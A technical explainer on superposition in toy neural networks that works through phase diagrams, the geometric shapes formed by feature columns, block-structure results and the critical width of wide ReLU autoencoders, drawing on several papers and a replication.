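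The derivation assumed that lengths and capacities could be chosen freely, so we must still check that some W produces them. The dedicated features get perpendicular columns with squared lengths v_i. The columns for the shared features come from a matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1, as in the previous section, where each column's squared length equals its capacity. Multiplying this matrix by √μ leaves the capacities unchanged and makes the squared lengths μC_i. The resulting W is optimal because no weights can do better than the solution of the less restricted problem.

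When k is below 3, each L_i is concave, so the earlier argument applies and the m features with the largest coefficients get a dimension each. (Kurtosis cannot be less than 1. At k = 1, every x_i^2 equals 1, the target is a constant, and the bias alone can produce it.)

Steadily falling coefficients can produce all three outcomes in one network. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025) uses a quadratic target whose coefficients fall as a power of their rank. The example here instead uses coefficients v_i = 0.7^i, with 20 features and five dimensions, to allow comparison with the first ReLU experiment. At a density of 0.1, the formula gives the following allocation.

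| Features, in order of coefficient | Capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 each | Dedicated |
| 4 | 0.82 | Shared |
| 5 | 0.53 | Shared |
| 6 | 0.33 | Shared |
| 7 | 0.19 | Shared |
| 8 | 0.10 | Shared |
| 9 | 0.03 | Shared |
| 10 to 20 | 0 | Ignored |

Six features share two dimensions. At a density of 0.01, only two features have their own dimensions, 13 share the other three, and the network ignores five. At densities of 0.6 and above, the network keeps the five most important features and ignores the rest.

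In the earlier estimate, the ReLU network also stored nine features at a density of 0.1, but eight of them were in antipodal pairs, with half a dimension each, whereas the quadratic network can give a feature any fraction of a dimension. The fact that both totals are nine means little, because a coefficient and a loss weight are different quantities.

### One feature among six

To draw a phase diagram, Scherlis and colleagues gave one feature the coefficient V and all the others the coefficient 1. One example has n = 6 features and m = 3 dimensions, with uniform active values and a density of 0.1, so k = 18.

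While all six features share, their capacities add up to m when

μ = (k − 1)(n − 1 + V) / ((k − 3)m + 2n).

For these numbers, μ = 17(5 + V)/57, and the first feature's capacity is

C_1 = [57V/(5 + V) − 2] / 15.

At V = 1, C_1 is (9.5 − 2)/15 = 0.5, as it must be when six identical features share three dimensions equally. Setting C_1 to 0 gives V = 10/55, or about 0.18, below which the network ignores the feature. Setting C_1 to 1 gives V = 85/40 = 2.125, above which the network gives the feature its own dimension.

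| V | Capacity of the first feature | Its squared length | Capacity of each other feature | Squared length of each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Once the first feature has a full dimension, the other five divide the remaining two, and raising V further changes nothing for them.

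Sharing dimensions lowers the loss. At V = 1, the six shared features have a total loss of 10.7, compared with 3 × 17 = 51 if three of them each had their own dimension and the others were ignored.

The same steps give both thresholds for any n, m and k above 3. The network ignores the first feature when

V ≤ 2(n − 1) / ((k − 3)m + 2(n − 1))

and gives it a dedicated dimension when

V ≥ (k − 1)(n − 1) / ((k − 3)(m − 1) + 2(n − 1)).

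At a density of 0.01, k is 180, and the thresholds for six features in three dimensions are 10/541 (about 0.018) and 895/364 (about 2.46). Making the features ten times rarer divides the lower threshold by about ten but changes the upper one by only 16%.

As k grows, capacity becomes proportional to the coefficients, with C_i approaching m times v_i divided by the sum of all the coefficients, so the upper threshold approaches a limit. If the first feature has a full dimension, the other n − 1 features share the remaining m − 1 dimensions equally. Each gets (m − 1)/(n − 1) of a dimension, which is 0.4 in this example, so V must be 1/0.4, or 2.5, to keep capacities proportional to coefficients. In general the limit is (n − 1)/(m − 1), and a feature whose coefficient is at least that large gets its own dimension at every density.

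With only one dimension there is no such limit, because the upper threshold becomes (k − 1)(n − 1)/(2(n − 1)) = (k − 1)/2, which grows without bound as features become rarer. With three features in two dimensions, a coefficient of up to 2 can lead to sharing when features are rare, whereas in the ReLU comparison the extra feature got its own dimension above an importance of 1.

### The phase diagram

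Repeating the calculation at different densities gives the diagram for six features in three dimensions.

| Density p | Kurtosis k | Ignored up to V of | Dedicated from V of | Capacity at V = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.6 | Below 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.125 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 | 0.70 |
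| Approaching 0 | Unbounded | 0 | 2.5 | 0.69 |

At low kurtosis, the feature switches directly from being ignored to having its own dimension as V passes 1. Above a kurtosis of 3, a band of shared solutions appears around V = 1 and widens as the features become rarer. From left to right across the band, the feature's capacity rises continuously from 0 to 1. In the last column, a moderately important feature has its own dimension when the data is dense, but only part of one as sparsity increases and sharing adds less to the loss.

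The band begins at the critical point, where k = 3 and V = 1. All features have the same constant marginal value there, so moving capacity between them doesn't change the loss. Any allocation that uses all three dimensions is optimal. The loss is 6 whether three features get a dimension each, all six get half a dimension, or the allocation is anywhere in between.

Gaussian features have a kurtosis of 3, which helps to explain this indifference. At k = 3, the two sums in the loss have the same factor, and together they equal twice the sum of the squared entries of W^T W − diag(v), where diag(v) is the matrix with the coefficients on its diagonal. Minimising this sum means finding the rank-m matrix closest to diag(v), a standard problem whose solution keeps the m largest coefficients. If the coefficients are all equal, rotating the feature space leaves the sum unchanged, so representing single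 features gives no lower loss than representing mixtures of them. Kurtosis above 3 breaks this symmetry in favour of sharing dimensions, while kurtosis below 3 favours storing features separately.

All of this describes the best weights. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks on the quadratic task, the resulting diagram matched the predicted one.

### How close the analogy with physics is

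Scherlis and colleagues describe a "striking resemblance" between their diagram and that of a physical system with a second-order phase transition. In both, a line of abrupt, first-order changes ends at a critical point, beyond which the change is gradual. Water, for example, boils with a sudden drop in density below its critical temperature, but above that temperature its density changes smoothly as the pressure falls.

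The slope of the best loss with respect to V is 2(k − 1)(V − q_1). When k is below 3, the slope drops from 2(k − 1) to zero at V = 1, where the network starts storing the feature at full length. This is a first-order change, like the one in the ReLU diagram. When k is above 3, q_1 changes continuously, so the slope does too. Only the slope's rate of change jumps, at the two edges of the band. In the older classification from physics, which is based on derivatives, this makes the transition at each edge second-order.

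The comparison is weaker for capacity itself. The difference in density between water and steam shrinks to zero as the critical point approaches, but the jump in capacity does not shrink, because the feature goes from 0 to a full dimension at every kurtosis below 3. Scherlis and colleagues therefore suggest using the derivative ∂L/∂C_i as the order parameter, the quantity physicists use to tell phases apart. At V = 1, the first feature's marginal value is (k − 1)^2/2 if the network ignores the feature and 2 if it has its own dimension. The gap between these values is 1.68 at k = 1.8 and shrinks to zero at k = 3, as the density difference does at the critical point.

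The quadratic network also differs from water beyond the critical point. Water has no boundary there, so a path around the critical point leads from liquid to vapour without crossing a transition. In the quadratic network, every path from ignored to dedicated at high kurtosis crosses both edges of the band, and the marginal value has a kink at each. Scherlis and colleagues name these kinks as the most important difference, because the marginal value is only piecewise smooth.

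They also doubt whether the model has a meaningful counterpart to critical exponents, the powers that describe how quantities grow or vanish near a critical point. One candidate follows from the formula for C_1. At V = 1, capacity responds to a small change in V at a rate of

(n − 1)((k − 3)m + 2n) / (n^2 (k − 3)),

which grows as 1/(k − 3) near the critical point. In the simplest theories of magnets, the response to a weak magnetic field grows by the same inverse law as the temperature approaches its critical value. In the quadratic network, this happens because the curvature of each L_i is proportional to k − 3, so near the critical point there is almost nothing to hold the allocation in place. The exponents of real materials, by contrast, depend on how fluctuations spread through a very large system, and the exact solution contains no fluctuations.

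## Why shares settle at particular fractions

Shared features in the quadratic network had capacities such as 0.82, 0.53 and 0.33, with no preferred values. In the ReLU autoencoder, a shared feature often gets exactly 1/2, 2/3 or 2/5 of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues found these fractions by making all the features identical, so only sparsity varied between networks.

### The uniform experiment

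The network had n = 400 independent features of equal importance and density, and m = 30 hidden dimensions. For each sparsity level, Elhage and colleagues divided m by the sum of the squared weights. That sum roughly counts the stored features, so the ratio gives the number of dimensions per stored feature. The exact sizes matter little as long as n is much larger than m. Doubling m doubles the number of features stored.

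As sparsity rose, the ratio of dimensions to features stayed near 1 over one range and near 1/2 over another, rather than falling steadily. At 1/2, the network had arranged its features in antipodal pairs, with two features pointing in opposite directions along the same dimension, so 30 dimensions held about 60 features.

On dense data the network behaves like a linear one. With identical features, a linear network reaches its lowest loss whenever the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1. The squared weights then add up to 30, so the ratio is 1 whether W gives 30 features their own dimensions or spreads all 400 over the hidden layer. Elhage and colleagues give this as the reason individual features did not cluster at a capacity of 1.

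They did cluster at several lower values, each of which corresponds to a geometric shape formed by the columns of W.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature | Positive overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | None |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | None |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | Some |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | Some |

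A square antiprism consists of two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees relative to the other. The corners of each shape in the table have equivalent positions, so its features have equal capacities. These capacities add up to the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so each capacity equals that number divided by the number of features.

Redwood Research and OpenAI included this experiment in their replications. Elhage and colleagues found the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and thought it probably depended at least partly on their toy model. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later added that the shapes were often cleaner when more features competed for space, and seemed cleaner after longer training.

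### Packing points on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how to arrange n mutually repelling charges on a sphere to minimise their energy. Atiyah and Sutcliffe (2003) explain in *Polyhedra in physics, chemistry and geometry* that two charges sit at opposite points, and four or more sit at the corners of a polyhedron.

The connection comes from the loss on inputs with one active feature. Suppose that the stored columns all have length 1, the biases are zero and the active feature has the value 1. The stored features then lose only

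Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)^2.

The columns can be treated as points on a sphere, with the sum as their energy. Unlike electric charges, two columns repel each other only when they are less than 90 degrees apart, because the ReLU removes negative overlaps.

This difference gives 1/2 a special role. An m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m nonzero columns without any positive overlap, as a short argument shows:

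1. Take one column and remove its direction from all the others.
2. The remaining parts still have no positive overlaps. The step subtracts a product of two overlaps, neither of which is positive, so the result can only fall or stay the same.
3. At most one other column disappears completely, namely one that pointed in exactly the opposite direction. Two such columns would overlap positively with each other.
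4. Each dimension therefore accounts for at most two columns.

Antipodal pairs reach this limit. A network can store 60 features in 30 dimensions with no error when only one fires, but a 61st feature must cause some positive interference. Consistent with this limit, only the shapes in the table with capacities below 1/2 have positive overlaps.

Going past the limit brings little benefit at first. With five very rare features in two dimensions, two antipodal pairs and a dropped feature lose about 0.333p, nearly all of it from the dropped feature. A pentagon with unit columns and no bias loses about 0.318p from interference between neighbours. With such a small difference, the extra collisions in a pentagon can easily outweigh its advantage at moderate densities, which helps to explain why pairs persist over a wide range. (A negative bias and longer columns make the pentagon better than this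 estimate.)

Shapes with the same capacity can also differ in energy. Eight features each have a capacity of 3/8 whether they sit at the corners of a cube or a square antiprism. In the cube, each feature has three neighbours with an overlap of 1/3, for an energy of 0.33 per feature. In the antiprism, each has two neighbours with an overlap of 1/3 and two with an overlap of 0.14, for an energy of 0.26. The antiprism is also the solution for eight electric charges.

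Shapes without positive overlaps all have zero energy, so this formula cannot rank them. Their ranking depends on column lengths, biases, and inputs with several active features. In the earlier comparison, a triangle with unit columns and no bias never had the lowest loss, yet triangles appeared in trained networks. A triangle can achieve a lower loss with shorter columns and a positive bias.

Take n = m + 1 identical features, and let W ignore only the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The columns form a simplex, the general name for the series that starts with the antipodal pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron. If every bias is p/2, output i before the ReLU is

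x_i − (average of all n features) + p/2.

Every output is wrong by the same amount, the difference between p/2 and the average of the n features. The total expected squared error is n × v/n = v, which equals the loss from dropping one feature and using the best bias in its place. The ReLU reduces the error further by raising negative outputs to zero, which is closer to the true value because features are never negative.

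With two features, negative outputs occur at every density below 1. So when the features are equally important, sharing a dimension is better than ignoring one of them at all those densities. With full-length columns, sharing was better only below a density of 4/7. On fully dense data, a triangle still produces some negative outputs but an antipodal pair with these shorter columns does not, so the triangle has a slightly lower loss than this pair plus a feature with its own dimension.

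### Small shapes inside a large hidden layer

The columns in the uniform experiment lie in 30 dimensions, but the shapes they form occupy only one, two or three. Elhage and colleagues found a clue in the solutions for five and seven charges. Five charges form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. If five features shared its three dimensions equally, each would have a capacity of 3/5. Elhage and colleagues instead saw 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each of the other two, which form an antipodal pair.

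The pentagonal bipyramid splits in the same way, into five features with a capacity of 2/5 and two with 1/2, instead of seven with 3/7. Mathematicians call such a combination a tegum product, which places smaller shapes in perpendicular subspaces around the same centre. Features in different subspaces do not interfere, so few features can add errors to any one output. Elhage and colleagues suggest this is why low-dimensional shapes appear even in a wide layer.

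Scherlis and colleagues proved that some division of this kind is unavoidable when a network uses all its capacity. If the capacities add up to m, the weight matrix must have the form

W = Q B P.

Here P reorders the features and Q rotates the hidden space. B is zero outside a set of blocks, and no two blocks share a row or a column. Each block is a multiple of a semi-orthogonal matrix, one whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Conversely, every matrix of this form uses all m dimensions.

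Each block covers its own group of features and its own subspace of the hidden layer, which is perpendicular to the other blocks' subspaces. A feature with its own dimension forms a block by itself, and an ignored feature has a column of zeros. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) identifies semi-orthogonal matrices with tight frames, which are sets of vectors spread evenly over all directions of a space.

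The theorem follows from the earlier result that, at this limit, every column lies in one eigenspace of WW^T. The columns in each eigenspace spread evenly over it. If block k occupies m_k dimensions and has the eigenvalue μ_k, its features satisfy

q_i = μ_k C_i

and their capacities add up to m_k, where q_i is again the squared length of column i. Within a block, squared length is therefore proportional to capacity. If all n_k columns in the block have the same length, each feature has a capacity of m_k/n_k.

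This explains the fractions in the table, but not why the blocks are so small. A single block could hold 71 features of equal length in all 30 dimensions, giving each a capacity of 30/71 and using the capacity just as fully. The fractions also don't always determine the shape, as the cube and the antiprism show. Ivanov and colleagues point out that only the simplex is determined by the number of features and dimensions in its block, and even then reversing one column would leave every capacity unchanged. The loss must therefore determine the block sizes and the signs of the overlaps.

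### What large and small blocks allow

Three features in two dimensions are enough to compare the two types of block. For a small-block solution, take the columns

(1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

The first feature is a block with one dimension to itself, and the other two form a second block, an antipodal pair in the remaining dimension. The three capacities are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Doubling the length of both columns in the pair changes no capacity, because neither overlaps with the first column. The pair must have exactly one dimension in total, so moving 0.2 of a dimension to it from the first feature would require merging the blocks.

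For a large-block solution with capacities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, take

(0.894, 0), (−0.316, 0.707) and (−0.316, −0.707).

This matrix is semi-orthogonal, so each column's squared length equals its feature's capacity. As shown earlier, such matrices allow any split of the two dimensions, but the split fixes the column lengths. Stretching all three columns to length 1 changes the capacities to about 0.75, 0.62 and 0.62, and their total falls to 1.99.

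As a column in a large block grows longer, its capacity rises and it becomes more nearly perpendicular to the other columns. When its capacity reaches 1, it separates into its own block, and its length can then vary freely. If its capacity falls to 0, the column vanishes.

The quadratic network can put all its shared features in one large block without increasing its loss, because its best solution already makes squared length proportional to capacity. The autoencoder needs columns of length near 1, and in a large block, equal lengths would force equal capacities, however much the features differed in importance. With small blocks, one feature can have half a dimension and another two thirds while both columns keep a length near 1. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this explains why the two networks differ, but they do not prove that small blocks minimise the autoencoder's loss.

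Larger blocks also make a layer harder to interpret. When blocks are small, a suitable rotation of the hidden layer makes each axis respond to only a few features, but with a large block, an axis can respond to many features whatever the rotation.

### Six features in three and in five dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues tested how much depends on the activation function by training both types of network with squaring, ReLU and GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. In the network that outputs a single sum, they changed the function in the target as well as in the hidden layer. Each network had six features, one of which varied in importance, and either three or five hidden dimensions.

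With all three functions and both widths, the summing network's diagram kept the general shape described for squaring, with a jump at mild sparsity and a steady rise in capacity at higher sparsity. The autoencoder's diagram instead had a large region where capacity stayed close to 1/2, the value antipodal pairs would produce, and a wider shared region overall, although some details depended on the activation function.

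The networks differ most in how they represent very important features. In the autoencoder with three dimensions, a feature could remain shared even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen in the summing network or in the autoencoder with five dimensions.

Counting pairs explains the difference for the ReLU autoencoder. Give the varied feature importance I and the other five importance 1, and suppose that the network uses only pairs, dedicated dimensions and dropped features. Three antipodal pairs store everything at a cost of

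p^2 (5 + I)/6.

If the important feature gets its own dimension, the other five have two dimensions left. Two pairs hold only four of them, so the network must drop one. The cost becomes

v + 4p^2/6.

With v = p/3 − p^2/4, a dedicated dimension is better only when

I > 2/p − 5/2.

| Density p | Importance above which a dedicated dimension is better |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 197.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,997.5 |

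This is a rearrangement of the boundary for two features in one dimension. Arranging the other five features as a pentagon would lower the threshold, because none of them would have to be dropped. But the threshold would still grow roughly as 1/p, because the pentagon's positive interference shrinks only in proportion to p, while the collisions in a pair shrink in proportion to p^2.

With five dimensions, the important feature can have one to itself, three of the others can each have their own, and the last two can share the fifth as a pair. No feature has to be dropped, so the important feature gets a dedicated dimension as soon as its importance exceeds 1. In general, when features share dimensions in pairs, giving one feature its own dimension forces another to be dropped if the number of other features, n − 1, exceeds 2(m − 1), the number that fit into the remaining dimensions.

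The quadratic network avoids it because it can divide two dimensions equally among five features. Its threshold for a dedicated dimension therefore stays below the earlier limit, which is 2.5 with three hidden dimensions and 1.25 with five. The loss depends on the square of the coefficient, so a coefficient of 2.5 multiplies the loss from ignoring a feature by about 6. This is still far below the thresholds for rare features in the autoencoder.

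Even when every feature has the same density, whether a very important feature gets its own dimension depends on the task and on how many other features need space, as well as on its importance.

### A replication and a regime of diffuse sharing

Bal repeated the uniform experiment on a smaller scale in a July 2026 preprint. The ReLU autoencoders had 20 hidden dimensions and 1, 2, 4 or 8 times as many features, all equally important. Bal trained three networks from different random seeds at each of seven sparsity levels, and classified a feature as dedicated if it scored above 0.9 and as shared if it scored between 0.1 and 0.9.

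With 20 features, every feature had its own dimension at every sparsity after enough training. With shorter training, about 8% of features appeared to share dimensions at a sparsity of 0.95, and 82% at 0.99. The larger networks had the following average fractions of features classified as dedicated.

| Sparsity S | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
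| 0.3 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row cannot be literally true, because 20 dimensions can hold at most 20 dedicated features, or one eighth of 160. The likely cause is the error in Bal's scoring formula described earlier. On dense data, when the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, the formula gives every nonzero column a score of exactly 1, however small its true share. The upper rows therefore probably show where networks keep the dense, linear-style solution, not where features have their own dimensions.

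On this reading of the table, networks with 40 features leave that solution at lower sparsity than networks with 80 or 160. This contradicts Bal's caption, which states that a higher ratio of features to dimensions requires less sparsity before sharing dominates.

At the most extreme setting, with 160 features and a sparsity of 0.99, no feature counted as dedicated or shared under Bal's thresholds, although the network had stored all of them. Bal calls this diffuse sharing, in which each feature overlaps slightly with many others instead of belonging to a pair or another small shape.

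Diffuse sharing gives a much lower loss than antipodal pairs would. Bal reports a loss of 0.136, which the preprint defines as a sum over all features. Twenty antipodal pairs would store 40 features and drop 120, for a loss of about 0.40.

The average score and column length imply a typical overlap of about 0.3 between two columns. A bias of −0.4 would cancel an overlap of that size when one other feature fires. A feature at full strength would still produce an output of 1, because the average squared column length is 1.40. Bal does not report the biases, so this explanation is an inference.

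The corrected capacity is about 0.11 per feature, close to the 0.125 that each would get if 160 features shared 20 dimensions equally, so the arrangement resembles a large block. The main disadvantage of a large block disappears when all features are identical, because equal lengths and equal capacities are then both desirable.

Bal leaves open whether diffuse sharing is a distinct phase. Elhage and colleagues' networks had 13 features per dimension, compared with 8 in Bal's, and they found that more competition and longer training often gave cleaner shapes. Bal's networks might divide into smaller blocks under those conditions, but Bal did not test this.

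## Wide layers with thousands of features

Diffuse sharing appeared in a layer with only 20 dimensions. Language model layers have thousands, and their columns can be arranged in too many ways to compare one by one. Theories of wide layers instead describe the overlaps between columns statistically, by their typical size.

*Emergent phases of superposition* uses this approach to determine when a wide layer stores every feature and when it drops some. The network is the tied ReLU autoencoder from the first section, with all features equally important. The important quantity is E = np, the average number of features active on an input. The calculations below use active values between 0 and 1. The paper uses values between 0 and 2, which multiplies every loss by four but doesn't change any threshold.

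### Why dedicating every dimension is never best

Suppose m features each have their own dimension, the network drops the rest, and all features are independent with density p. The network can store one more feature by placing it opposite one it already stores. As in the first phase diagram, this lowers the loss whenever p is below 4/7.

When features are rare, storing an extra one reduces the expected loss by about p/3, where p is the probability that a feature is active, while collisions add only p^2/3. If 50 of 10,000 features are active on average, p is 0.005, and the reduction is about 200 times as large as the loss added by collisions.

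The argument only rules out a network in which each dimension represents just one feature. Some features might still keep their own dimension, and the comparison doesn't show how many more features the network should add. The argument also depends on the two features rarely firing together.

### Ten thousand identical features

The same paper trained networks with n = 10,000 and E = 50 at many widths to see how many features they add. Every column started with length 1 and a random direction.

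In narrow layers, statistically identical features split into two groups. One group kept columns with lengths of order 1, while the other group's columns shrank almost to zero. The biases split the same way. As the layer became wider, the first group grew until it included every feature, and all the columns then had nearly equal lengths. The split disappears at a width the paper calls the critical width, m*.

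The number of stored features was always greater than m, so even the narrowest layers used superposition. The paper counts stored features with

r = (Σ_i q_i)^2 / Σ_i q_i^2,

where q_i is the squared length of column i. If k columns have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. The fraction r/n rose continuously to 1, and ten random seeds gave almost the same values.

The paper therefore calls the change a continuous phase transition, although it is sharp only in the limit where E and m are large and n is much larger than both. The fraction of stored features changes gradually, but the change for an individual feature is still abrupt, because few columns have intermediate lengths.

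### Deriving the critical width

The critical width follows from comparing the loss from dropping a feature with the interference from storing it. Suppose the network stores r features whose columns have length near 1 and are spread evenly over the m dimensions.

1. Each stored feature has a capacity of m/r. By the capacity formula, its squared overlaps with the other columns add up to r/m − 1, so a typical squared overlap is about 1/m when r is much larger than m.
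2. On average rp stored features are active, and their values have an average square of 1/3. The interference on one output therefore has a variance of about rp/(3m).
3. Most stored features are inactive on any given input, and their outputs should be zero. A negative bias removes most of the interference on them. In the limit of rare features, the best bias is about √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations of the interference, where log is the natural logarithm.
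4. The bias also lowers the outputs of active features. Longer columns correct part of this error and leave about a quarter of the squared bias. Storing a feature therefore adds a loss of about

p × rp log(1/p) / (6m).

5. Dropping a feature adds about p/3.

If the network stores all n features, the two losses are equal at m = E log(n/E)/2, which is about 132 for E = 50. But each added feature also increases the interference on every feature already stored. To include this effect, we minimise the total loss

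r^2 p^2 log(1/p) / (6m) + (n − r) p/3.

The minimum is at r = m / (p log(1/p)), as long as this is less than n. It reaches n when

m* = E log(n/E),

which is twice the first estimate. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the critical width is 50 × 5.3, or about 265.

The critical width grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so adding inactive features requires few extra dimensions. With 50 active features, going from 10,000 features to a million less than doubles the critical width, to about 495. With 10,000 features, increasing the number of active features, E, from 10 to 100 raises the critical width from about 69 to about 461.

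The trained networks agree with this estimate up to a constant factor. In the paper's comparisons for E = 50, networks with at least 350 dimensions count as storing every feature. The general formula also contains a factor that depends on the distribution of active values and equals 1 when they are uniformly distributed from zero upwards. According to this factor, more varied active values should raise the critical width, but they lowered it in the trained networks. Solving the approximation numerically correctly gives a lower width, so the simple formula is more reliable for the effect of E and n than for the exact width.

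The formula also agrees with Bal's result in the extreme setting of 160 features at a density of 0.01. There E is 1.6 and the predicted critical width is about 7, so a layer with 20 dimensions should store all of the features, as Bal found. This is only a rough check, since the theory assumes that many features are active at once.

### The loss on each side

Substituting the best r into the total loss gives two simple expressions for the average loss per feature:

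(p/3) × (1 − m/(2m*)) below the critical width

(p/3) × m*/(2m) above it

For n = 10,000 and E = 50, they give the following values.

| Width m | Features stored | Share of a dimension per stored feature | Loss relative to dropping everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,900 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 100 | 3,800 | 0.03 | 81% |
| 265 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 50% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 13% |

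Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, so it grows in proportion to E and depends little on width. Above the critical width, all of the loss comes from interference. The loss then falls as 1/m and grows roughly as E^2, because more active features mean more outputs to get right and more interference on each.

The two expressions have the same value and slope at m*, so only the curvature jumps there, whereas in the two-feature phase diagram the slope of the best loss jumps.

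The trained losses followed these trends, except that the ratio of stored features to dimensions peaked near the transition. In the table, the ratio is constant below the critical width. The paper attributes this difference to the logarithm, which would have to be much larger than 1 for the ratio to be constant.

Above the critical width, trained networks had a slightly lower loss than the theory predicts. The theory treats interference as Gaussian, but interference between the trained columns had a lighter positive tail than a Gaussian, and only positive interference can pass through the ReLU. Wide networks therefore still benefit from the ReLU blocking negative interference, which is also why small networks formed antipodal pairs.

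The number of active features can also vary more than it would by chance. In networks with E = 20, increasing this variation raised the critical width, as well as the loss in layers wide enough to store every feature. If all features always fired together, however, one direction could record whether they were active.

### Unequal features

The paper next gave the features unequal densities, with p_i proportional to i^(−a), where i is the feature's rank and a larger a makes the densities more unequal. Word frequencies in natural language also follow a power law of this form, with a ≈ 1.

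With 10,000 features and E = 10, narrow layers stored the most frequent features first. Increasing *a* lowered the loss at a given width but raised the critical width, because the rarest features were stored only in wider layers.

The paper used leverage scores to measure how much space each feature received, after rescaling every stored column to length 1. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions and a = 0.2, the average score was 0.1, and more frequent features had higher scores than rarer ones. The more frequent features also received less interference, so they needed a less negative bias and a shorter column.

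A calculation that treats the differences in density as small predicts the direction of these effects but overestimates their size. The differences are not small even at a = 0.2, where the most frequent feature fires about five times as often as the average one.

In a wide layer, how dedicated a dimension is to one feature is a matter of degree. When 1,000 dimensions hold 10,000 features, a frequent feature might get noticeably more than a tenth of a dimension but still far less than a whole one. Measuring the fraction each feature gets is more informative than calling it "shared", because that label covers nearly every possible fraction.

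The boundary between stored and ignored features can also blur. It stayed clear for values of a up to about 1, but at a = 2, column lengths in narrow layers decreased smoothly with rank, and the features no longer fell into two groups. Word frequencies have a close to 1, near the edge of the range where the boundary is clear.

All these networks had equal importances, but the derivation extends roughly to unequal ones. Suppose that all features have the same density and interference falls evenly on all of them. Each added feature then puts the important features at risk along with the rest, and the critical width becomes

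m* = E log(n/E) × (1 + I_avg/I_min)/2,

where I_avg is the average importance and I_min the lowest. If the least important feature has a tenth of the average importance, the critical width for E = 50 rises from 265 to about 1,460. A network that gave important features more space would probably need less. So a low importance can still cause the network to drop a feature that is otherwise like the rest.

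### The symmetric solution

Earlier work solved the wide network by assuming it treats all features alike. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied identical features with separate encoding and decoding matrices, whose product M replaces W^T W.

As n grew to 8,192, the diagonal entries of M in the trained networks approached a common value, and the biases approached a common negative value. The off-diagonal entries looked like noise, and no small group of them dominated an output. In one network with 512 features and a density of 4.5%, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01.

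Only three numbers then affect the loss: the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the variance of the interference. The network can choose the first two freely. With the diagonal scaled to 1, the variance has a minimum of

v × (n/m − 1),

where v is again the variance of one feature. The minimum follows from the limited rank of M, and it requires M to be symmetric with all its nonzero eigenvalues equal. This is the case for a tied network whose columns all have the same length and spread evenly over the layer, like a single large block in the previous section.

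To test whether anything else matters, Cowsik and colleagues built such a matrix by hand. They randomly chose m rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s with perpendicular rows, and used the columns of this smaller grid, divided by √m, as feature directions. The resulting M has a pattern resembling a Persian rug, which trained networks lack, yet its loss is essentially the same as theirs. So the detailed arrangement of overlaps hardly affects the loss, at least for many identical, independent features. In small networks, it did matter whether two columns pointed in opposite directions or the same direction.

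The loss per feature is about p/3 when m/n is much smaller than p, and falls to order p^2/(m/n), up to logarithms, when m/n is much larger than p. In terms of E, the second expression is E^2/(nm), as in the theory of the critical width.

For narrow layers, the symmetric solution stores every feature weakly, whereas the other theory predicts that the layer drops some features completely. Cowsik and colleagues found that the diagonal entries varied widely when n, p and m/n were small, and suggested that the networks' small size was the cause. A split into stored and dropped features would also make them vary, and *Emergent phases of superposition* found such a split with 10,000 features. Small size may therefore not be the whole explanation, although the two studies used different decoders.

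The loss alone does not clearly distinguish the two solutions. When *Emergent phases of superposition* forced all columns to have the same length, which prevents the network from dropping individual features, the loss curve had a similar shape and bend. Researchers have to look at a network's columns to find out whether it has dropped features.

Cowsik and colleagues also showed that changing the activation function can improve the loss only slightly for rare features. Any decoder that processes each output separately, or only filters some of them out, has a loss of at least order p^2/(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Such a decoder can remove false signals from inactive features, but it cannot separate an active feature's value from the interference added to it. They leave correlated features as an open problem.

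### Recovering only which features are active

Finding out which features are active is easier than recovering their values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* studies the easier task for features that are always 0 or 1. It takes W as given instead of training it, and examines when the output is nonzero for exactly the active features.

If features fire independently, recovery depends on the typical interference. The paper sets each bias to subtract the average interference plus half the column's squared length. Output i is then correct as long as the interference differs from its average by less than half the squared length of column i. For evenly spread columns of length 1 with small overlaps, all n outputs are correct with high probability when the average number of active features is well below m/log n. The log n factor comes from requiring every output to be correct at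 once.

The width required by this guarantee grows with the number of active features in a similar way to the critical width, but it is much larger. For 50 active features out of 10,000 and a 99% chance of success, the formula requires about 6,700 dimensions even with the smallest possible overlaps. This is a sufficient condition, so narrower layers may also succeed.

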